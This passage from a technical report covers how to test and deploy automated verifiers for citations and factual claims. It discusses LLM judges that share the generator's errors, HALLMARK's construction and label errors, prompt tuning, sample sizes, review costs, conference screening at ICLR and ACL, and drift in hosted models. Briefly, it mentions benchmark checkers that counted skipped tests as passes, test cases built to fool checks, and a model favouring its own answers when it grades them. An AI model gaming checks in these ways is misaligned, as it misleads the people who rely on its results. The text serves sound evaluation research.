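| Combining three separate criteria | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains are useful, but the judge still chose wrongly in more than a fifth of comparisons, and the tasks involved computer work rather than factual claims. Averaging also can't correct an error that affects every run.

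The evidence favours using rules to check anything with an exact answer, such as whether a quotation appears on a page, and a language model to judge whether the page supports the claim. The model should not be able to override a failed exact check. The combined system still needs testing, because a weak model will miss errors of meaning however good the rules are.

### When the judge and generator make the same mistake

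The risk that a judge shares the generator's mistakes is clearest when a model grades its own work. *SAGE* (2025), a study of search-based judging, had GPT-3.5 grade its own answers to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. The model marked 81% of its answers correct without search but only 64% with search, which is close to the 63% from a comparison with reference answers. That comparison measures overlapping words, so the near match may be partly luck, but the fall from 81% suggests that evidence removed much of the model's bias towards its own answers.

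This matters for OpenAI's public tests, in which o3 graded its own answers as well as those of the GPT-5 models. According to the card, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. If o3 was more likely to miss its own mistakes, the real gap would be larger. If OpenAI's models tend to make the same mistakes, o3 would miss some in every model's answers, and all the error rates would be too low. Web access should reduce both effects, but comparing o3's grades with those from another company's model would help show how much remains.

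Giving the judge a page doesn't always stop it from relying on memory. In one demonstration, Adam and Kliegr had GPT-4 judge whether a passage supported the claim that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence. The passage explained how animals produce light but never mentioned phosphorescence. GPT-4's response included an acknowledgment of this omission, but it also added an explanation of phosphorescence from memory and accepted the passage as support. The claim is true, but the same reasoning could lead the judge to accept a false claim that it and the generator had both learned.

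Search gives the generator and the verifier another way to share errors, because both may find the same wrong page. Suppose a generator makes 100 false claims, 30 of them copied from pages that rank highly in search results. A verifier that finds those pages will pass all 30. If it catches 90% of the other 70, its detection rate is 63%. Adding a second verifier of the same quality that uses the same search engine raises this only to about 69%, even if their other mistakes are independent. If each verifier instead caught 90% of all 100 claims, with independent mistakes, together they would catch 99%. Tests with planted errors can miss this problem completely, because there usually isn't a web page that confirms a planted error.

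A verifier can reduce the overlap by excluding the pages that the generator cited and searching for the question instead of the claim. A search for "How many Academy Award nominations did *City of God* receive?" is less likely to favour pages that repeat the wrong number than a search that includes that number. The verifier should also check whether the remaining pages are independent, since several news sites may have copied one press release. Alvessa's verifier lacks this protection because it reads the same retrieved records as the writing model. It can catch a statement that misreports a record, but if the record is wrong, both models will rely on the error.

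## Building a test set and tuning the verifier

To measure how often a verifier is wrong, its builder has to run it on outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. The choice of those outputs can affect the measured error rates as much as the verifier itself does. If the set has no unusual but correct references, the false alarm rate will look too low. Fabricated references that are easy to spot will inflate the detection rate.

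### Collecting and labelling the items

A test set for the sample specification, which covers references to journal articles with a DOI, could have three parts:

| Part | Items | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| References that the generator wrote in normal use | 400 | Shows which errors occur and how often |
| Correct references with one planted error | 300, with 60 for each of five errors: nonexistent DOI, changed title word, wrong author, wrong journal, wrong year | Measures the detection rate for each type |
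| Correct but unusual references | 300, including translated titles, organisations as authors, different print and online years, and articles from last month | Finds false alarms |

The generator's own references are the most realistic test cases, but if 5% of them are wrong, 400 references contain only 20 errors. The builder can add more errors by altering correct references. The builder can also run the verifier on both versions of each reference, to check that the verifier flags the altered one because of the alteration.

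Unusual test items can reveal problems that don't show up on ordinary ones. HALLMARK consists mostly of machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023 but also includes 35 real preprints from February 2026. Kim and colleagues found that 15 of 18 verifiers flagged all 35.

Labellers shouldn't rely on the database that the verifier consults. Suppose Crossref has a wrong detail for 3% of articles. Labellers who rely on it will label correct references to those articles as wrong. The verifier will flag the same references, and the test will count these false alarms as detected errors. The measured false alarm rate could then be zero even though the verifier would flag 3% of users' correct references. Labellers can avoid this by checking each reference against the article itself. They should also work without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and two people should label each item so that the builder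 knows how often careful readers disagree.

The builder then sets aside some items for the final test and uses the rest for tuning. All versions of a reference belong on the same side of the split, because a reference with a planted error shares most of its text with the original. HALLMARK's two main public sets follow this rule, so no faulty entry in one comes from a paper that appears as a valid entry in the other. In its hidden test set, however, 109 of the 244 faulty entries are altered references to papers that appear as valid entries in the public data. Results on the hidden set therefore show how a tool handles new errors in partly familiar papers.

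### How HALLMARK was made

Kim and colleagues took most of HALLMARK's 1,036 valid entries from DBLP, a computer-science index, and chose papers from five machine-learning conferences. They kept an entry only if its DOI worked (when it had one), its title appeared in at least two databases, and its authors and venue were consistent.

The 1,490 faulty entries come from four sources. A program altered fields of real references, for instance by swapping author lists between papers. Language models, mainly GPT-5.1, wrote 280 fictional references. Other entries were designed to defeat particular checks, for example by attaching a real DOI to an unrelated title. The remaining 108 are real errors from published papers and other documented incidents.

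A test set built this way may contain clues to its answers. To check, the team trained a simple classifier on features such as title length, number of authors and whether there was a DOI. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always answering "faulty", so the clues seemed weak. But when a similar classifier was tested on just one type of error, real papers cited with wrong details, it caught 46.8% of them with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. It had no database and couldn't interpret the text. The first check averaged over all error types, so it missed a clue that affected a few of them.

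The main comparison covers 13 independent tools and 1,119 references. Detection rates range from 0.218 to 0.916 and false alarm rates from 0.043 to 0.702. The table shows eight of the tools, with Youden's index, J:

| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.614 | 0.146 | 0.47 |
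| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.228 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.21 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 catches about as many errors as the two Claude models, but mainly because it flags most references, good or bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same J, but Gemini misses half of the errors, while GPT-5.1 flags two-fifths of the good references. All the language models in the table answered from memory, and companies have released stronger ones since.

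An overall detection rate also depends on the mix of error types. HALLMARK has roughly similar numbers of most types, but complete inventions dominate the 72 real cases described earlier. Weighting each type's detection rate by its share of those 72 cases raises GPT-5.1's overall rate from 84% to 89%, which matches its measured rate on the 46 real cases in this part of the benchmark. The same calculation raises bibtex-updater's rate from 82% to 96%, putting it ahead of GPT-5.1. Publishing a rate for each type lets users calculate an overall rate for the mix they expect.

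Planted errors aren't always easier to catch than real ones. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the references altered by a program but only 66% of those written by language models. Real errors also tend to affect several fields of a reference at once. In the public data, 79% of the real cases had more than one wrong field, compared with 13% of the program-altered references. On the main set, bibtex-updater caught every reference with several wrong fields and 75% of those with one.

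### When the tool and the test have the same authors

Kim and colleagues leave bibtex-updater out of the ranking and treat its results as an upper bound, because they developed the tool alongside HALLMARK's error types. Some of HALLMARK's sub-tests mirror steps in the tool. If the team overlooked a kind of error while writing the tool's checks, they probably overlooked it while writing the benchmark too.

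The choice of valid references may favour the tool even more. The tool searches Crossref, DBLP and Semantic Scholar, and the team's selection rules excluded most real papers that aren't in these databases, so those papers couldn't cause false alarms. Kim and colleagues respond that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses no database, had the same false alarm rate of about 5%. But Gemini's rate was low partly because it flagged very little, so the comparison doesn't show how the tool would handle papers missing from its databases.

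On a separate set of 341 hand-checked ChatGPT references, the tool had a detection rate of 92.9% and a false alarm rate of 7.6%. That detection rate is above the supposed upper bound, which is better read as a warning than as a strict limit. The rate was probably this high because 139 of the 169 faulty references were completely invented, and the tool flagged all of them.

Results outside machine learning depend on how the valid references were prepared. In a set of mostly biomedical references, the tool flagged 37.5% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues blame much of this on poor data, such as authors' initials and inconsistent years. On the cleaner biomedical set described earlier, with details copied from Crossref, the false alarm rate was 11.2%. But real bibliographies also contain initials and inconsistent years, and references copied from Crossref have the same form as one of the tool's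 own sources. The two sets also cover different papers, so cleaning may explain only part of the difference. Users who don't clean up their references first should probably expect a rate above 11.2%.

### Wrong labels

Even careful labels contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked HALLMARK's faulty entries against live databases and found that 27 entries labeled as fabricated in the main set were real papers. They found 52 across both main public sets.

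Of the 27, 23 were among the 113 model-written references in the main set. The team had asked the models to invent papers, but the models sometimes reproduced real ones. An automatic filter had removed about 12% of the generated references because their titles and authors closely matched real papers, but it missed these 23. Every generated "error" therefore needs checking, even when the model was told to invent it.

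Wrong labels favour verifiers that make the same mistakes as the labellers. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 19 of the 27 real papers and Opus 4.7 flagged 8. Under the old labels these flags counted as detected errors, although they were false alarms:

| False alarm rate | Old labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 13% | 16.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 15% | 15.4% |

Correcting 2.4% of the labels reversed the order of the two models. Sonnet had appeared better under the old labels, but Opus does under the corrected ones, though the gap is too small to show that either model is really better. If 10 of the 513 references labeled valid in this set were actually wrong, even a perfect verifier would appear to have a false alarm rate of 2%.

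A vote among language models would have repeated many of the 52 mistakes. Kim and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel the 52 real papers, mixed with 80 real-world fabrications. The majority was right about 97.5% of the fabrications but only 33% of the real papers. The second figure is somewhat lower because the scoring counted undecided answers as flags.

People should recheck every item on which the verifier and the label disagree, and a random sample of the items on which they agree. The sample is needed because the verifier and the label can agree and both be wrong, as with SAFE and its crowd workers.

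### Faults in the test program

The program that runs the test can also have bugs, and its errors may look like ordinary results. To test bibtex-updater on ChatGPT's references, Kim and colleagues wrote a converter that turned the references into bibliography entries. The converter dropped the last author from lists in the form "A, B, & C" and deleted the ellipses in shortened lists. As a result, bibtex-updater flagged some correct references for missing authors. It also flagged some references that did have wrong authors, but only because of the missing name, and the test counted these as detections.

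The fault therefore raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A stricter verifier also raises both, so the totals would not have looked odd. The team found the problem only by examining every false alarm and missed error individually.

Another fault affected a comparison of ways to weight easy and hard errors. The program looked up the false alarm rate under the wrong name and used a default value each time. False alarms therefore couldn't affect the score, and the published comparison showed only how the weighting changed detection. Scoring a dummy verifier that flags everything would have revealed the fault, because such a verifier should score badly but would have scored perfectly here.

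Widely used benchmarks have similar problems. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 267 tasks from existing tests of AI agents. Each task has a program that decides whether the agent succeeded. They removed 45 tasks because their checking programs or answer keys were faulty. For 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents' work on the command line, the program counted skipped tests as passes.

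Before a full run, the builder should check the test program itself by following a few references with known verdicts through conversion, lookup and scoring. This check should include comparing the text that reaches the verifier with the original reference, since HALLMARK's converter fault occurred between those two points.

### Testing the test set

VerifierBench also tests whether a set of cases is good enough to expose a bad verifier. Its retained 222 tasks have 4,993 cases, which include correct solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the check. Yin and colleagues require each task's cases to expose these faulty verifiers:

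| Faulty verifier | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Passes everything | A wrong output |
| Flags everything | A correct output |
| Passes only the expected answer | A correct output in another form |
| Has one deliberately altered check | An output whose verdict depends on that check |

They also rerun the cases to make sure the verdicts don't change, and look for identical inputs with opposite labels.

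Running trivial verifiers helps show whether a high score means much. In HALLMARK's main set, a program that flagged every reference would get an F1 score of 0.70. F1 combines flag precision and the detection rate, and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, also scored 0.70, because it flagged 98.5% of the references. Its J was 0.01, so its verdicts were almost worthless.

A builder can find out whether the test set covers a check by altering that check and rerunning the test. For example, if turning off the year comparison in a citation verifier changes no verdicts, no case in the set depends on that comparison. HALLMARK is of little use for testing year comparisons, because none of its 14 error types is simply a wrong year in the past. Its team left out 34 of ChatGPT's references whose only substantive errors were in the year, volume or pages, since no type fitted them. A tool with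 a broken year comparison could therefore do well on HALLMARK and still fail the sample specification, which is why the proposed test set includes 60 wrong years.

VerifierBench mainly measures how well AI agents write verifiers. An agent sees a task's instructions and environment, then writes a program that must accept every valid solution and reject the rest. Across 19 models using the same agent software, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall. Its programs rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones.

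In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the mistaken rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, right or wrong. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program with a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query used in valid solutions, and the program rejected all nine valid solutions. While writing the program, the agent had tested it on its own solution, which didn't include the query, and even that test never passed. The agent would have found the problem if it had kept working until the program accepted one complete, correct example.

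The banking example also shows why a person or system other than the verifier's builder should write some of its tests. Sion and April (2026) point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that someone who misreads a specification can put the same misreading into both the program and its tests. Even a builder who understands the specification will tend to test only the situations that come to mind.

In a study of three software services with 46 planted faults, tests written by a language model in a fresh context, without the builder's earlier work, caught more faults than the builder's own tests. Using a model from another company didn't increase detection. The independent tests occasionally specified the wrong result, so someone still had to check them. This was a small study of software, but the same approach could work for a citation verifier. A second person or model can write test references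 from the specification alone, before seeing the matching rules.

### Tuning thresholds and prompts

Once the tuning data are ready, the easiest setting to change is the threshold for raising a flag. This works well for title similarity, as described earlier, but less well for a language model's stated confidence. Kim and colleagues searched for the best confidence threshold for each of eight models. For seven of them, the best threshold raised F1 by less than 0.4 percentage points over the default of 0.5. Models tend to repeat a few confidence values, and both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B typically gave 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. Its F1 rose by 8 points, but its false alarm rate rose to 34%.

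Prompt wording makes a much bigger difference. The team tried four prompts with four models on 150 references. The results for two of the models were:

| Prompt | GPT-5.1: detection | GPT-5.1: false alarms | Sonnet 4.6: detection | Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 91% | 58% | 91% | 12% |
| Without the list of error types | 80% | 42% | 74% | 10% |
| Encourages abstaining | 80% | 25% | 67% | 1.5% |
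| Shortened | 72% | 21% | 76% | 7% |

Changing the prompt's wording moved the false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points for three of the models, and by at most about 4 points for the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' ranking stayed nearly the same, but a published false alarm rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

The best prompt also depends on the model. The default gives Sonnet its highest J (0.79) and GPT-5.1 its lowest (0.33), so anyone who replaces the model inside a verifier should tune the prompt again. GPT-5.1's rates in the table look particularly good with the prompt that encourages abstaining, but they exclude the 19% of references it left undecided. If most outputs are correct, Sonnet's drop in false alarms from 12% to 1.5% may be worth the errors it misses. J can't be used to decide this, because it gives false alarms and missed errors equal weight.

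Automated searches for better prompts show why the final test needs separate data. Kim and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt after examining its failures, to improve Claude Haiku 4.5 as a verifier. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct references that pass:

| Data | Original prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
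| 200 references used for tuning | 70.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| 831 separate test references | 70.2% | 76.1% | 5.9 points |

About two-fifths of the apparent gain disappeared on new references, even though the team had forbidden the program to copy titles or author names into the prompt. The remaining gain was useful. On the test references, false alarms fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but detection also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%.

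### Learning checks from labelled mistakes

Tuning can also change the checks themselves. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a system that writes short Python checks from examples of correct and incorrect outputs. A language model first proposes several sets of checks. The system runs them on the labelled examples, picks a promising set, and shows a model some wrong outputs that the set accepted and some correct ones it rejected. The model identifies loopholes and unnecessary restrictions, then writes up to three revised sets in a separate call. The search runs for 20 rounds and favours accurate sets with few checks.

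Each finished set contained only one to six checks, so a person could read them all. On GPT-4.1's outputs for ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, the F1 score of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 to 85.1 (out of 100). When the researchers applied the improved checks unchanged to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they scored 49.7, the same as the initial checks on those outputs. Other sets transferred better. GPT-5.4's checks for competition mathematics, for example, scored 80.1 on GPT-4.1's answers and 74.8 on Gemini's.

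The higher scores seem to come from the same examples that guided the search, so they are probably too high. Testing on Gemini's answers is fairer, but the benchmark questions are the same, so a check that depends on details of those questions could still appear to transfer. A stricter test would use new questions as well as another model's answers. For a citation verifier, that would mean using new papers, with references from a different generator.

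This method suits errors that follow a pattern, such as references with a shortened author list but no "et al." The builder can read a proposed rule and reject it if it relies on a coincidence in the examples. The method can't replace a source of record, however, because a short program can't determine which papers exist, no matter how many labelled references are used to build it.

### How many items are enough

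Splitting the proposed test set in half leaves 30 planted errors of each type for the final test. If the verifier catches 27 of the 30, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be much lower or higher:

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.55 to nearly 1.00 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.74 to 0.98 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 270 of 300 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

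Thirty errors are enough to show that a check is badly broken, but too few to choose between two good verifiers. Kim and colleagues calculate that a comparison of two tools on 30 items of one type might reliably detect only differences of about 36 percentage points or more. Most of HALLMARK's error types have 30 to 80 examples in the main set, so small differences between tools on a single type mean little.

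Running both verifiers on the same items lets the builder concentrate on those where their verdicts differ. Even then, small differences in score can be unreliable. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differed by 0.3 points in F1 on 1,119 references, well within the range of chance. Four months earlier, Opus had been ahead on the same references with the same prompt.

These intervals assume that the items are independent. If 20 of the 30 errors come from one carelessly written document, they may all have the same cause, and the real uncertainty is larger. Taking a few references from each of many documents gives more information than taking all the references from a few documents.

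The lower the false alarm rate, the more correct references it takes to confirm it. A verifier that passes all 30 correct references in a test could still have a false alarm rate of almost 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the builder needs about 300 correct references in the final test and no false alarms among them.

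## Deciding whether to deploy, arranging human review and re-testing in use

A verifier that does well on a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in use, because flag precision depends on the base rate π as well as on the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. The formula given earlier, πd / [πd + (1 − π)f], is easier to use as a ratio of true flags to false alarms:

true flags / false alarms = (d / f) × π / (1 − π)

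The verifier contributes only d/f, so a different base rate changes every verifier's precision but not their order. At a base rate of 2%, π / (1 − π) is 1/49. A verifier's detection rate must then be 49 times its false alarm rate before even half of its flags are right. The three verifiers below, with rates that Kim and colleagues measured on HALLMARK, fall well short of that. The counts are per 1,000 references, 20 of them wrong:

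| Verifier | d | f | True flags | False alarms | Missed errors | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 49 | 10.5 | 1 in 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 18.1 | 151 | 1.9 | 1 in 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 18.2 | 688 | 1.8 | 1 in 39 |

In every 10,000 references, DeepSeek catches one more error than Opus but raises about 5,400 more false alarms. If a person needs three minutes to check each flag, reviewing the flags for a conference with 500,000 references would take about 1,500 hours with Gemini, 4,200 with Opus and 17,700 with DeepSeek.

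A conference also learns very little from whether a paper has any flags. With a false alarm rate of 5% and independent mistakes, a paper with 50 correct references has a 92% chance of at least one flag. Keeping that chance to 10% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. In practice false alarms cluster in certain bibliographies, so fewer papers would be flagged, but they would still include many sound ones.

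### Estimating the base rate

The evidence for a base rate of 2% is loose, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because audits usually count papers with at least one bad reference, and the share of references in published papers that are bad may be much lower. After removing text-extraction errors, *GhostCite* flagged 2,530 of 2,199,409 references in papers from eight AI and security conferences, or about 0.1%. This isn't a true error rate, since the check compared only titles and the papers go back to 2020, before ChatGPT. If the true rate were 0.1%, only one in 106 of Gemini's flags and one in 171 of Opus's would be correct.

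Invented citations are more common in text straight from a language model. The 13 models that *GhostCite* tested invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. At 14%, about half of the flags from Opus would be right, so a verifier that would overwhelm a conference with false flags could be very useful to someone who has just asked a chatbot for references.

The safest approach is to check a random sample by hand from the setting where the verifier will run, and use it to estimate the base rate of errors. The sample has to be fairly large. If 500 references contain ten errors, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%.

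### When a missed error costs more than a review

Flag precision doesn't account for the errors a verifier misses. To include them, suppose each review costs one unit, each missed error costs c units, and reviewers are always right. Using Opus to check 1,000 references then costs 169 + 1.9c units. Reviewing a verifier's flags costs less than doing nothing if c is greater than 1 divided by the flag precision, or about 6 for Gemini and 9 for Opus.

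The table adds Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater as a tool, which detected 99.0% of errors with a false alarm rate of 43.1%. The lowest cost in each column is in bold:

| Total cost per 1,000 references | c = 10 | c = 100 | c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **163** | 1,107 | 10,539 |
| Opus 4.7 | 188 | **357** | 2,049 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 444 | 462 | **642** |
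| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 724 | 884 | 2,486 |
| A person checks every reference | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Gemini is cheapest when c is between about 6 and 13, Opus between about 13 and 160, and Sonnet with the tool between about 160 and 2,800. Above that, a person should check everything. A wrong journal name in a draft might cost less than a single review, while an invented software package that installs malware could easily cost more than a thousand reviews.

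DeepSeek is never the cheapest choice. Kim and colleagues suggest it, or a model with tools, for cases where a missed error is very costly or people will filter the flags later. The advice makes sense for the model with tools. But DeepSeek's flags cover 71% of the references, and by the time its few extra detections are worth that much work, Sonnet with the tool costs less. (As with other results that involve bibtex-updater, Sonnet's figures may be optimistic.)

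Limited reviewer time can change the choice of checker again. If reviewers have time for only 60 flags per 1,000 references, they can check all of Gemini's and find nine or ten errors. A random 60 of Opus's flags would contain about six errors. Reviewers would find more by starting with Opus's most confident flags, if its confidence separates correct flags from false ones.

### How ICLR and ACL screened references

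The machine-learning conference ICLR described its 2026 screening in a retrospective on the review process. An automated system extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and with a web search. The organisers acknowledged "a significant false positive rate". For example, the system flagged papers with non-English titles that the authors had translated into English.

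Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, checked the flags first. The program chairs, who run the selection process, then checked all of them again, so at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference without further review, but authors could appeal. Counting all kinds of violation, it rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without further review. The organisers say the reference checks partly explain the high number, but they don't give a separate count of rejections for hallucinated references.

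ACL, the language-processing conference, ran its automated check much later, on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous. Program chairs and senior area chairs reviewed all the flagged citations, and the conference rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted. After a meeting with the ACL executive, the organisers added that these papers would have to go through normal resubmission. They did not mention a false alarm rate or an appeal channel in their statement.

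The field already had this problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

Screening only after acceptance would have cut the number of ICLR papers to check by almost three-quarters, to 5,355. But a mistaken rejection does more harm at that stage, because the author loses a publication and may already have booked travel. An appeal channel therefore matters more.

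Neither conference published both the number of flags and the number that reviewers confirmed, which together would give the flag precision. Publishing those two numbers, along with the number of successful appeals, would help other conferences decide whether to use a similar system.

Vendors' accuracy figures can't fill this gap. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports GPTZero's claim that its reference checker is more than 99% accurate. GPTZero's chief executive also told her that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions, though the retrospective doesn't name the system used. Even if a checker caught 99% of wrong references and passed 99% of correct ones, a third of its flags would be false alarms if 2% of references were wrong, and 91% would be if 0.1% were wrong. A program that passed every reference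 would be 98% accurate in the first case and 99.9% in the second. GPTZero had a person check every flag in its own study of NeurIPS papers.

### Why a person should decide

A flag shows only that a reference didn't match the records the verifier found, but it is in effect an accusation against the paper's author. Kim and colleagues advise against using verifiers to reject papers automatically or to screen authors for misconduct, since no database lookup can establish intent. Even a reference that is wrong may have an innocent explanation. In a statement to Goldman, the NeurIPS board suggested that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the citation.

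Human review reduces false accusations but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a reviewer recognises every real error but wrongly confirms one false alarm in 50. Then 14% of confirmed flags would be wrong with Opus and 43% with DeepSeek, because the reviewer sees many more false alarms with DeepSeek. If a second reviewer must also agree, and makes independent mistakes, the figure for Opus falls to about 0.3%. Much of that benefit disappears if the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion or repeats the same search.

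Reviewers also need a rule for confirming that a reference is hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the reference also contains demonstrably false details. A missing author or venue isn't enough. A strict rule like this matters most for works that indexes cover badly, such as the non-English journals and media outlets that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* mentions as common causes of false alarms.

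One way to meet the second condition is to open the journal issue named in the reference and find a different article on those pages. The rule will miss some invented references that are too vague to disprove, which seems acceptable when the penalty is rejection.

Kim and colleagues recommend that every flag show which databases the verifier searched and what each returned, so that authors can respond without having to work out how the tool functions. Appealing should also be easy. If the author supplies a working identifier or a database record, the reviewer should check that the record matches the reference, because an invented reference can carry a real paper's DOI. If it matches, the reviewer should remove the flag without a hearing.

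False alarms affect some authors more than others, because verifiers flag far more correct references from conferences whose papers have no DOIs. The gap in false alarm rate between the best and worst conferences was 1.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.3 for bibtex-updater and 69.5 for GPT-5.1. An overall rate can hide such differences, so whoever runs a verifier should measure the rate separately for recent papers, papers without DOIs and non-English sources before using it on authors' work.

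### Auditing the passes

Reviewing flagged outputs reveals false alarms, but nobody normally checks the outputs the verifier passed. If the verifier stopped detecting a whole type of error, reviewers would notice only that there were fewer flags.

The remedy is to check a random sample of passes by hand. If the true share of errors among the passes is q, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when q is 0.01, so a sample of 300 with no errors shows, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of passes are wrong. For any error-free sample of reasonable size, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a close approximation of this upper limit. With one error in 300 the limit is about 1.6%, and with two it is about 2.1%.

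An upper limit of 1% on the share of passed references that are wrong is weak evidence of a good verifier when errors are rare. If 2% of references are wrong, a verifier that passed everything would have only 2% errors among its passes. For a verifier with the false alarm rate of Opus, a limit of 1% shows only that it catches at least 58% of errors. At its measured detection rate, about 0.23% of its passes would be wrong, and about half of all 300-item audits would find no errors. Showing that the share is below 0.25% takes an audit of about 1,200 passes with no errors.

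The auditor should receive passes and flags mixed together, without the verdicts, because someone who knows the verifier passed a reference may check it less carefully. Including a few references with planted errors would show how often the auditor misses an error. The audit should also cover items the system releases after an abstention, as a separate group, because they are more likely to be wrong.

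### The same model name, a different verifier

A verifier's error rates can change although nobody has touched its code. Kim and colleagues tested two Claude models on 5 May 2026 and again on 2 September, using the same model names, references, prompt and settings:

| Model | Detection, May | Detection, September | False alarms, May | False alarms, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.752 | 0.906 | 0.072 | 0.154 |
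| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.781 | 0.916 | 0.127 | 0.161 |

The team attributes the difference to changes in the hosted service. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain shifts this large. When they ran GPT-5.1 three times, its F1 score had a standard deviation of only 0.002, although that was a different model.

Whether Opus became better or worse depends on how harmful a missed error is. At a 2% base rate, flags per 1,000 references rose from 86 to 169, while missed errors fell from about 5 to 2. That is 27 more reviews for each additional error caught. A conference that had arranged just enough reviewers in May would have had about half as many as it needed in September.

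The overall rates also don't show how many individual verdicts changed. When the team compared verdicts from the two dates on the same inputs, Opus gave the same answer for 90% and Sonnet for only 75%. Yet Sonnet's false alarm rate rose by just 3.4 percentage points, so anyone who watched only that rate could have missed that a quarter of its verdicts had changed.

A dated model version, if the provider offers one, reduces this risk, but most of the model names in the study were undated.

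### Papers newer than the training data

Error rates can also rise because the references change while the model stays the same. Kim and colleagues built a second set with 300 correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 faulty ones. Models that answered from memory had these false alarm rates:

| Model | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
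| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (May) | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (May) | 7.2% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, and it flagged most of the papers it couldn't have seen or had barely seen. Its detection rate rose from 84% to 96% because it flagged so many papers. Someone who tracked only the detection rate would have concluded that the verifier had improved.

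The problem grows as a model ages. If 30% of the correct references in a bibliography are recent, Llama's overall false alarm rate rises from 15% to 33%, and the share of recent papers will keep increasing until someone replaces the model. Newer training data helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, still flagged 41% of the correct references in the newer set.

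The two Claude models' rates barely differed between the older and newer papers. The models may be better at detecting when they lack information, or their training data may have included these records. The rates being compared should come from the same run. Comparing Opus's September rate for old papers (15.4%) with its May rate for new ones (7.3%) would wrongly suggest that it did better on recent work.

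Kim and colleagues added a reminder to the prompt that the model's knowledge has a cutoff date and that it should answer "uncertain" instead of guessing. GPT-5.1 then raised no false alarms among the recent references it gave a verdict on, but it abstained on 94% of the recent set and 53% of a sample of older references. Sonnet was more selective, abstaining on 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones, and its false alarm rate on recent papers fell from 18.6% to 9.7% in that test. The reminder helped Gemini 2.5 Flash less, and the model still flagged 47% of the correct recent references it gave a verdict on.

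A simple rule in the program may work better than relying on the model to detect gaps in its training data. If a reference is dated after the training cutoff, the verifier can ignore what the model learned in training and use only live records, abstaining when the databases aren't yet up to date.

### A re-testing routine

The test before release should therefore be the first of many. A workable routine could look like this:

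| When | What to run | What should raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 200 correct and 100 wrong references with known verdicts | More changed verdicts than on a normal day |
| Daily | Counts from ordinary use: failed lookups, abstentions and flags | A count outside its usual range |
| Monthly | 100 correct references published in the past few months | A higher false alarm rate than for older papers |
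| Monthly | A hand check of 300 random passes | More errors than the operator has decided to accept |
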